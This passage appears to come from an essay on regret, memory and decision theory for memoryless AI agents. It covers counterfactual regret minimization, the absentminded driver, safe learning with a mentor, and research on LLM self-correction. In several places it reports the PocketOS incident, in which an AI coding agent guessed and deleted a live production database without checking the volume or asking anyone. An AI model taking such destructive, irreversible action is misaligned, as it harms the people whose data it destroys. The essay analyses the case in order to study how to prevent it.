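Suppose the other players and chance would bring the game to a certain decision point half the time. On average, folding there is worth −1 and calling is worth +2, and the player currently calls a quarter of the time. The current mixture is worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−1) = −0.25. Multiplied by one half, that becomes −0.125, while always calling is worth 1 and always folding −0.5. So the regret for calling is 1.125 and the regret for folding is −0.375.

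*Counterfactual regret minimization* repeats this calculation at every decision point, adds the results to running totals, and applies regret matching at each point separately. If the regrets calculated above were the first at their decision point, the player would call every time in the next round. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that reducing regret at each point also reduces regret for the whole game. They used the method to solve simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

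The algorithm stores one total for each action at each decision point, so its memory requirement grows with the size of the game. Ten thousand decision points with three actions each need thirty thousand totals. Lanctot and colleagues give an upper limit on the average regret that is proportional to the number of decision points and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. The original proof assumes that players never forget what they learned earlier in the game, but Lanctot and colleagues extended the guarantee to some games in which players do forget, such as a dice version of poker where they remember only the sum of their two rolls.

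This is the theory's closest equivalent to asking which step of the PocketOS episode went wrong: using the token, not looking up the volume, or not asking Crane. But the algorithm can work out what every other action would have led to because it has the complete rules of the game and goes through the whole tree of possible moves in each round. Nobody has such a tree for a company's servers. An agent there can only estimate what would have happened if it had asked, and any error in the estimate is added to the totals.

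The algorithm needs the totals only while it is learning. After that, a program can play the average strategy from a fixed table. A memoryless agent could use such a table too, as long as the learning was done beforehand and the game hasn't changed since.

### How little memory is enough?

The most obvious way to reduce regret is to keep one number for every option, or "expert". The classical algorithm, multiplicative weights, does this. It starts every expert with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by 1 − εc whenever the expert's advice leads to a loss of c, where ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The learner follows each expert with a probability proportional to its weight. This works very well, but it requires storing n weights for n experts. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study how much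 memory the problem requires.

Srinivas and colleagues measure regret per day rather than in total. They proved that a learner choosing among n experts with an average regret of δ over T days needs at least on the order of n/(δ²T) bits of memory. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, the formula gives 10 for an average regret of 0.1 and 1,000 for an average regret of 0.01. Because the formula leaves out a constant factor, these numbers are mainly useful for their ratio, which shows that reducing regret tenfold raises the minimum memory a hundredfold. More days reduce the requirement because the learner has time to try the experts in small groups instead of following all of them at once.

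Peng and Rubinstein showed that a learner can nearly reach this limit even when an opponent chooses the losses, provided the opponent fixes them in advance. With memory S, the learner's total regret is about √(nT/S), so quadrupling the memory halves the regret. Their algorithm keeps a small pool of experts and regularly adds a few at random. To decide which to drop, it compares each expert's losses with those of an imaginary learner that always switched to whichever of the others was doing best at the time. An expert that can't beat this learner adds nothing to the pool, so the algorithm can forget it.

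Reducing regret is harder when the opponent can see the learner's past choices and adapt to them, as an attacker probing an agent's habits might. Peng and Rubinstein proved that the learner then needs roughly √n memory, where n is the number of experts, to bring its average regret towards zero, and that this amount is enough. With 10,000 experts, that is about 100 units of memory rather than 10,000.

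The lower limit in their proof applies only to what the learner stores between days, and it holds even if the learner has unlimited memory within each day. If an agent's episodes correspond to days, then a longer context can't make up for keeping nothing between episodes, unless the context itself reveals which option is best.

In both of these papers the learner sees how every expert's advice would have turned out, but an agent that skips a check usually sees only what happened after skipping. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem and call the options arms. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (Brukhim, Cesa-Bianchi and Ciliberto, 2026) gives an algorithm for K arms whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3) × K^(1/3), and whose memory grows only with powers of the logarithms of K and T. It divides time into blocks and keeps a small pool of arms. In each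 block it mostly plays the arms that look good, but it also tries every arm in the pool once, at a random moment, and treats that result as the arm's result for the whole block. With 10 arms, and ignoring the logarithmic factors, average regret falls slowly, from about 0.22 per round over 1,000 rounds to 0.02 over a million.

Brukhim and colleagues also studied a task in which the learner must commit in advance to a single arm that will be close to the best over some future period. In the worst case this takes on the order of K bits of memory, far more than keeping regret low does. It takes much less if only a few arms are good and the rest are clearly bad. Srinivas and colleagues had already noticed the same gap between the two tasks in the experts problem. A learner can therefore choose well overall without being able to name the best option, a little like the amnesic patient SL, who came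 to prefer the good decks without remembering the game. Writing down a rule such as "always use this tool" is closer to the harder task of committing to one arm.

These are worst-case results about large numbers of options, and they hide constant factors, so an engineer can't use them to decide how big a notes file should be. Choosing between two options takes very little memory, though more than zero, and what an agent stores matters as well as how much. Srinivas and colleagues describe a natural shortcut in which the learner drops each expert at its first mistake. This works with little memory when the best expert is almost never wrong, but when even the best expert errs regularly, the learner soon drops it along with the others. Similarly, an agent that stops skipping checks after one bad result risks abandoning the right policy, since the right policy can still go wrong occasionally.

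### A worked example: when to start checking

Suppose the agent with the volumes to delete works at one of two companies, and nothing in its context shows which. In the safe company, 0.1% of the volumes hold live data, and in the risky one, 5% do. The agent initially assigns a 90% chance to the safe company and 10% to the risky one. As before, the loss is 1 for a check and 100 for deleting live data without checking.

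The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. This is below the 1% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so a memoryless agent that minimizes its expected loss will skip the check. It will do so in every episode because it always starts with the same belief. In the risky company, it destroys live data about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, for a total loss of 5,000. Each choice is reasonable given what the agent knows, but the mistake is skipping the check across the whole sequence of episodes, which the agent never sees.

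An agent with one bit of memory can skip the check until it first destroys live data, then always check. In the risky company, this first happens after 20 episodes on average. The expected total loss is then 1,080 (100 from the destroyed data and 980 from the checks), nearly four fifths less than without the bit.

In the safe company, the same bit makes the agent do worse. The chance of at least one loss in 1,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and after the first loss the agent checks every volume. Its expected cost over the 1,000 episodes is about 431, compared with 100 for an agent that never checks.

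A better agent also counts its episodes and starts checking only if its first loss comes within the first 64. The chance of a false alarm in the safe company is now 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, and the agent still starts checking 96% of the time in the risky company.

| Agent | Cost in the safe company | Cost in the risky company | Average, weighted 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always skips | 100 | 5,000 | 590 |
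| Always checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks after its first loss | 431 | 1,080 | 496 |
| Checks only if the first loss comes within 64 episodes | 154 | 1,217 | 260 |
| Knows which company it is in | 100 | 1,000 | 190 |

The bare alarm lowers the average cost only modestly, from 590 to 496. Adding the count lowers it to 260, not far above the 190 for an agent that knew the answer from the start. The counting agent does slightly worse than the one-bit agent in the risky company, because in 4% of cases it sees no early loss and then never checks. A rule that also responded to a second loss would catch most of those cases.

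Anticipated regret can't substitute for the count. With the squared penalty described earlier, checking is worthwhile above a risk of 0.51%, so a memoryless agent facing an average risk of 0.59% would check every time. That prevents the disaster in the risky company but raises the average loss from 590 to 1,000. Random checking doesn't solve the problem either. A memoryless agent that checks 82% of the time has a cumulative regret of about 735 in both companies, and any other rate increases it in one of them. Across the two companies, the one-bit agent's regret is at most 331 and the counting agent's is at most 217.

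The cut-off of 64 comes from Bayes' rule. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the company is risky. A loss is 50 times as likely in a risky company as in a safe one, so each loss multiplies the odds by 50. An episode without a loss is slightly more likely in a safe company, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. If the first episode brings a loss, the probability that the company is risky rises to 85%, and the agent should start checking. If the first loss comes in the 64th episode, the chance that the next volume holds live data is 1.03%, just enough to justify a check. If it comes in the 65th, the chance is 0.99%, which is too low.

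Whether a loss justifies a change of policy therefore depends on how many deletions went well before it. An undated note of a loss can even mislead. Suppose a newcomer takes over after 1,000 episodes and finds only a note that the agent once destroyed live data. The note would almost certainly exist in the risky company, but it would also have a 63% chance of existing in the safe one. Bayes' rule then gives a risk of about 0.83% for the next deletion, so on this evidence alone the newcomer shouldn't check.

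An agent that keeps a count can also stop checking when the checks are unnecessary. Each check shows whether the volume held live data, so the agent can keep updating its count. With one live volume on record, it can go back to skipping the check once it has seen 64 harmless volumes, whether before or after the loss. An agent that refused every deletion would not get this information.

None of this takes much storage. The agent that counts to 64 needs 66 states, which fit into seven bits. An operator could keep the count instead and put a single word, "check" or "skip", into each session's instructions. But the operator would have to record the uneventful deletions too, because nobody can work out from a list of incidents alone how often deletions go wrong.

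## What should an agent do if it knows it will forget?

An agent that keeps a count can change its policy after a loss. If nobody keeps one, a single policy has to serve for every episode, and whoever chooses it has to allow for the forgetting. Game theorists use the term *imperfect recall* when a decision-maker forgets something it knew or did earlier. Their best-known example is the absent-minded driver problem.

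### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway leads home and has a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. He knows before he leaves the bar that the two intersections look the same and that he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

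Piccione and Rubinstein call his condition *absentmindedness*. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from forgetfulness, in which an agent forgets what it saw or chose but remembers that it has already made a decision. A memoryless agent can have both. If its context has no record of earlier sessions, it can't tell whether it is the first to attempt a job or the tenth.

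The driver can't plan to exit only at the second intersection. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Let p be his probability of continuing at any intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is therefore

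V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

| Policy | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at each intersection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
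| Remember passing the first intersection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

He has to randomize separately at each intersection. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed the result at every intersection, he would average only 0.5. Piccione and Rubinstein also give a proof, due to J. R. Isbell in 1957, that a lone decision-maker never needs to randomize unless it is absentminded. Randomizing helps the driver because he needs to act differently in situations that look identical to him. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more modern example, in which a recommendation system runs on many phones that are out of contact for a day and its makers want to learn what people like. They learn very little if every phone shows the same content, so each phone should choose at random.

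Most AI agents have a better option than choosing at random, because they can often look for signs of an earlier session, such as a log entry or the date on a file. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't use any outside aid to memory. A reliable sign of whether the driver had already passed the first exit would raise the average payoff from 4/3 to 4.

### Changing the plan on the road

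The driver may want to abandon his plan once he is on the highway. Suppose he can't randomize, so his best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. This plan takes him through both intersections, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would get him 0 at the first or 4 at the second, an average of 2, so he now prefers to exit. But he has learned nothing new, because he always knew he would reach an intersection. If he acts on this reasoning, he will exit at the first intersection and get 0.

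Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so at any intersection he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he keeps that belief and picks a new probability for the rest of the trip, the best choice seems to be to continue with probability 1/3, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. (Both figures exceed 4/3 because trips that reach the second intersection count twice.) But a driver who followed the new policy from the start would average only 1. The improvement isn't real, because the 60% is based on his following the old policy. If he reasons this way now, he would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection and usually exited there.

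Game theorists disagree about what he should do instead. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein explain that on this view the driver controls only his action at the intersection where he is, and must take his behavior at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to follow the best plan there. Exiting now yields 4 only if this is the second intersection, so its expected value is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing yields 1 at the second intersection and an average of 2 at the first, so its expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

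Itzhak Gilboa drops the bar and treats the driver as two separate agents, each taking the other's behavior as given. This again supports exiting with probability 1/3, but it also allows a solution in which one agent exits and the other continues. That would average 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't assign himself different roles. Barton Lipman describes a driver who assumes that he will follow any new policy from now on, but that it doesn't affect what he did earlier. Such a driver has no wish to change his policy only if he exits with probability 5/9, even though that averages about 1.19, which is worse than the best plan.

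On another view, the driver's choice at one intersection settles his choice at both. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* describes the two decisions as logically correlated purely because of his bad memory. He should then choose the probability that works best if he uses it at both intersections, which is the one he planned in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein deny that there is one right answer. They think there are several reasonable ways to analyze the driver's problem, though they find some of the proposals unconvincing, including Gilboa's.

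The dispute matters less for an AI agent, because a developer can set its policy in advance, as the driver can at the bar. Tewolde and colleagues point out that many people may run copies of the same agent, and that it can be useful to treat all the copies as one agent with imperfect recall. The developer's policy applies to every copy. The agent should also be suspicious of exceptions. If something in its context leads it to skip a check "just this once", it will probably do the same in every session with a similar context, so it should ask whether skipping the check would be a good policy in all of them.

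### Why fixing each decision separately can fail

Counterfactual regret minimization can find a good policy for players with perfect recall because their total regret can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Lanctot and colleagues show that this bound can fail when players forget, so their total regret may not shrink even though the regret at each decision point does.

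In their counterexample, a player starts in either West or East. She sees where she is and can either pass, for a payoff of 0, or continue. If she continues, half the time her opponent, who sees everything, ends the game and takes a small amount from her, say 0.2. Otherwise she must go left or right, but she has forgotten where she started. Going right wins 1 if she started in East and loses 1 if she started in West. Going left does the reverse.

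The algorithm treats the two starting places as equally likely when it evaluates her last choice, so left and right both average 0 and she has no reason to prefer either. If she is going to choose at random at the end, continuing loses 0.1 on average from either start, so she learns to pass in both places and her strategy stops changing. She would do better to pass in West, continue in East and always go right. That would lose 0.2 in a quarter of the games and win 1 in another quarter, for an average gain of 0.2 per game, so her total regret grows by 0.2 every game. She doesn't learn this strategy because she would have to change two decisions together, and neither change helps by itself.

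Agents that leave notes for each other could get stuck in the same way. If no session reads warning labels on files, writing them wastes time, and if no session writes them, looking for them wastes time too. Examining each session's decisions for regret would miss the better policy, in which some sessions write labels and others read them.

*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a player can guarantee an average payoff of at least −1. Another strategy in the same game leaves no counterfactual regret at any decision point, yet its average payoff can be arbitrarily worse than −1.

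Forgetting is often harmless, though. In a bluffing game with dice, Lanctot and colleagues had players remember only the last eight bids. This cut the algorithm's memory use by 85% and raised regret very slightly, although regret grew as the players remembered fewer bids. These results leave out absentmindedness, so they don't apply to the driver or to an agent whose sessions all look the same.

### Regret in the designer's program

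Finding the best policy in advance can also take too much computation. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard even when all the agent's decisions look the same to it, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The average payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, like the driver's 4p − 3p², but with more decisions the curve can have many separate peaks.

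Researchers therefore often look for something weaker, a *causal decision theory equilibrium*. This is a policy the agent can't improve by changing what it does on one occasion, assuming it follows the policy on all the others. The best policy always meets this condition, and for the driver it is the only one that does. In other problems, a very bad policy can meet it too.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payoff of 16x²(1 − x)². This would be the average payoff of an agent that makes four identical-looking choices, goes left each time with probability x, and wins 16 only for the sequence left, left, right, right. Its best policy is to toss a coin each time, which averages 1. Always going left has a payoff of 0 but is also an equilibrium, because changing only one of the four choices never produces the winning sequence.

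The same paper tests regret matching as a way to find these equilibria. For each kind of decision, the program calculates how much a one-time switch to each action would add to the average payoff. It treats these amounts as regrets and updates its running totals and probabilities as in the rock-paper-scissors example, until one-time switches no longer help. Gradient descent, the usual alternative, moves the probabilities in small steps in whichever direction increases the payoff.

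The researchers generated 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million positions. In some, the agent can't tell a test from real use. In others, it searches for suitable people, such as blood donors, and has to forget the unsuitable ones to protect their privacy. The rest are random.

| Method | Found the best value of any method | Converged |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching (four versions) | 70.5–73.8% of problems | 78.7–90.2% |
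| AMSGrad (gradient method with adaptive steps) | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Gurobi (commercial solver that seeks the true optimum) | 36.1% | 27.9% |

The comparison favored the gradient methods, because the researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad and reported the best one for each problem, while regret matching has nothing to tune. But the payoffs often differed only slightly. In the largest search problem, regret matching reached 26.71 and gradient descent 26.38. Regret matching can also do much worse. In the problem with four choices, its first step is so large that it lands on "always left" or "always right" and stays there, while gradient descent finds the coin toss if it starts close enough.

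In this work, the designer's program computes regret, but the agent has none. Before the agent has acted, the program keeps running totals of how much better other actions would have done in calculated play. When the program finishes, the designer can discard the totals and give the agent a list of probabilities. So a calculation based on regret can help a memoryless agent, even one with no functional analogue of regret, as long as the designer can describe the whole problem and its payoffs in advance.

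### Errors that nobody can correct

The learning methods described so far treat a bad result as a loss that later good results can outweigh. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behavior. That is unacceptable if a single mistake can do irreparable harm. An agent with a 0.1% chance of such a mistake in each episode has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without one. A rule that starts checking after the first loss comes too late, so the policy has to be cautious from the start.

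Many learning theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the environment resets after each episode. But resetting a memoryless agent's context doesn't reset its environment. For example, starting a new Cursor session would not have brought back PocketOS's deleted database, which was gone until Railway restored it.

Some definitions of regret also understate irreversible harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Some researchers measure regret by comparing an agent with the best policy from whatever position it has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell makes no further mistakes, because all its actions are equally bad. Plaut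 and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started, so the original mistake continues to count.

The mentor is also their solution. An agent can't safely learn about an untried action by trying it, but it can ask somebody who knows. In the 2024 model, the agent can ask in any round, and the mentor shows what they would do. Let aₜ be the probability that the agent's action in round t avoids catastrophe, and mₜ the same probability for the mentor's action. The agent's regret over T rounds is

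R = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T − a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through all the rounds safely and the agent has a 90% chance, the regret is the difference, 0.09. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of them.

Letting an agent ask for help isn't enough to keep it safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of rounds spent asking shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 regions, the agent has asked for help in 1,000 of them, and it acts a million times. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average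 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, as it might in their construction, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

To get a positive result, they make three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. The policy doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as the mentor.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.
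- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes weren't fatal.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks a mentor for help at random moments to update the weights. It then picks a policy, and the agent takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation before. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each disagreement can be.

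The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complicated. If n numbers describe a situation, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a million rounds would give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one number, and a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions with ten. A coding agent's situation would surely take more than ten numbers to describe. The result is still important because it shows that such learning is possible, and the 2025 paper extends it to agents that must also earn high rewards.

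The algorithm depends on stored answers, so a memoryless agent can't use it unchanged. The agent would treat every situation as new and ask the same questions in each episode. This wouldn't necessarily make it less safe, but it would never become self-sufficient, and the people answering might stop reading the questions carefully. An operator could store the answers for the agent, or training could teach it which irreversible actions are routine and which it should ask about.

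The PocketOS case is harder because the agent thought it was deleting staging data, so the situation may have looked familiar. The assumption about similar situations fails here, since a live volume and a test volume can look almost the same in the agent's context even though deleting the live one is far more dangerous. The agent would have had to check what the volume held before it could judge whether the deletion was routine.

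### Does anticipated regret add anything?

Anticipated regret seems well suited to a forgetful agent facing irreversible harm, because it works before the first mistake. But a skeptic could say that an agent should simply minimize its expected loss, and that imagining regret adds nothing. For a complete calculation, the skeptic is largely right. Writing E for an average over the possible states of the world,

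E[regret of an act] = E[income from the best act in each state] − E[income from the act]

The first term on the right is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so the act with the lowest average regret is also the act with the highest average income. Anticipated regret can change the decision only through a rule such as the squared penalty or minimax regret. The agent then gives up some average income to avoid a regret that it will have forgotten by the next episode.

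Agents often don't make a complete calculation, however. By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed, and it doesn't seem to have estimated the risk. Asking "what would I wish I had done if this volume turns out to be live?" makes an agent consider a possibility it had overlooked and look for an action that would be better in that case. A checklist could do this too, if it included finding out what a volume holds and whether anyone can undo the deletion. Imagined regret would have an advantage only if it also helped the agent notice dangers that weren't on the checklist. That seems plausible, but settling it would take experiments rather than decision theory.

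The question can also mislead. Even with the best plan, the absentminded driver fails to get home on seven trips out of nine. In the disastrous area he will wish he had driven on, and in the motel he will wish he had exited. He is right about each trip, but neither regret shows his policy was wrong, because no policy available to him gets him home every time. A better question is which policy he would want to have followed at every intersection that looks like this one. For an agent about to delete a volume, that question covers the many harmless deletions that look like this one as well as the disastrous one, so it doesn't automatically favor refusing.

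## Does noticing an error help before the episode ends?

Within an episode, even a memoryless agent can notice an error, work out what it should have done and try again. Whether this helps depends on how reliably it notices errors and whether it can still undo them.

### The reflection loop

In most methods for correcting errors within an episode, the agent makes an attempt, receives feedback, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, and tries again with the diagnosis in its context. The approach goes back to two papers from March 2023.

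*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the simpler of the two, had a single model write a draft, then criticize and revise it up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticized the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which the next version used. Over seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. Specific criticism worked best. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none.

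On math problems, however, the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback reported no errors in 94% of its answers, but only 75% of all its answers were right, so it missed most of its errors. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a reflection on it. In a simulated household, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for the lamp and failed. In its reflection, it wrote "I should have looked for the desklamp first" and noted which desk the lamp was on. It succeeded on the second attempt. This has all the parts of a functional analogue of regret, since the agent named a better alternative, attributed the failure to its own plan and then acted differently. Over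 repeated attempts, agents using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

Reflexion keeps one to three reflections at a time and uses them only for retries of the same task, so the note about the lamp is never used in another task. Methods that keep lessons for other tasks have their own problems. The researchers also reset the simulated house before each retry, but an agent that has deleted a live database can't count on a reset.

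In a further experiment, reflection helped only when the model could also test its code. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt. Letting it write and run tests without reflecting didn't change that rate. Letting it reflect without tests lowered the rate to 52%, because the model couldn't identify when its code was already right and made harmful edits. With both, it solved 68%. The method also depended on reliable tests. On another set of problems, where 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, the method lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%.

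### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When the researchers used the answer key to stop each model as soon as it was right, accuracy rose, reaching 97.5% for GPT-4 on the math problems. But using the answer key removes the hardest part of the task, knowing when to leave an answer alone.

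Huang and colleagues also questioned some of the earlier gains. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without reflection, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. Extra attempts can also help without reflection. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the math problems with one answer and 88.2% by majority vote among nine answers. Several copies of the model criticizing one another reached only 83% with the same number of answers.

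*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports a related finding, that models can fix an error once somebody shows them where it is. This is encouraging for agents because a failed command or an error message often shows at least roughly where the error is.

Later models that answer without extended reasoning still had trouble correcting themselves. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five of them on materials science, and self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where most first answers were right. A model that reacts to a mistake it hasn't made can therefore do worse than one that never reviews its answers.

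### What training changed

Researchers then began to use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. This method adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. In *ScRPO* (2025), for example, a model learns from rewards when and how to correct itself, instead of following a fixed instruction to review every answer. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their working at length before answering, often write "Wait" and recheck a step.

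Much of this checking achieves little once the model has reached an answer. In the models that *First Try Matters* (2025) examined, reflection after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also did more of it on easier problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected just five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting.

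Reasoning models seem to do most of their real correction while still working toward their first answer. *FoE* (2026) found that 67% of the corrections they made within their first solution were real. In most of the others, the model changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and these "fake" corrections became the most common kind in later solutions. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked a small reasoning model's chance of success by interrupting its working about every thousand tokens and having it finish the problem many times from there. The chance generally rose during successful attempts, with occasional reversals, and stayed low during failed ones.

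These were mostly tests of reasoning, in which the model received no new information between answering and checking. An agent that runs a command sees the result, so checking afterwards should help it more. But because the evidence comes from the result, the agent may not discover its mistake until the command has done the damage.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* also tested a remedy. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after its first wrong answer and prompted it to identify the cause, consider what it could have done differently and change its strategy. The model then corrected some errors it had previously failed to correct. The prompt's three steps are almost exactly the three parts of a functional analogue of regret, although the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers also used the prompt only after wrong answers, so the model didn't have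 to notice the error itself.

### When past errors cause more errors

Agents usually make many decisions in an episode, with their earlier errors still in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of these errors on later turns, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running sum and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the sum goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57.

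Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly. Some decline is to be expected, because small risks add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

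With p = 0.99, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. But this assumes that p stays the same, and the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous sum by the right amount, so a wrong sum in the history didn't automatically make the next turn wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the error rate rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next text, since another error is a likely continuation after a series of errors. The experiment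 measured only behavior, so it can't show whether emotion-like states inside the model also play a part.

Larger models handled long tasks better but still self-conditioned. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't self-condition, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less prone to continue a pattern. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to past answers, so they seem to have ignored their errors rather than learned from them.

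Other fixes had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the sum at every turn helped the Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner, and the thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking. Deleting older turns worked better, but only because the task never requires information from those turns.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures by agents in more realistic tests. They estimate that errors stemming from earlier errors contributed to about 20% of failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in a third. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which steps in such tasks were wrong.

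*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed this up with a 400-step ledger task in which Qwen3-8B, without thinking, had to number each entry. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When each later message began with the last valid number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

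Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, which led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Stating the correct count each time prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder just after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, four recovered but later relapsed, and only four stayed correct to the end. Reminders can also make performance worse. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every step, the model made mistakes in spotting duplicate entries within 25 steps in every run. These results come from one small model and a very simple counting task, and the reminders were always correct because the experimenter supplied them.

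In both studies, the models' wrong sums and counts were all in the context, but nothing marked them as wrong, so the models built on them. Shinn and colleagues found that a question-answering agent's accuracy improved by 8 points more when it read its latest failed attempt with a written reflection than when it read the attempt alone. A log of shortcuts might similarly encourage an agent to take more of them, unless something in the context marks them as mistakes.

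### A record of what the alternatives would have cost

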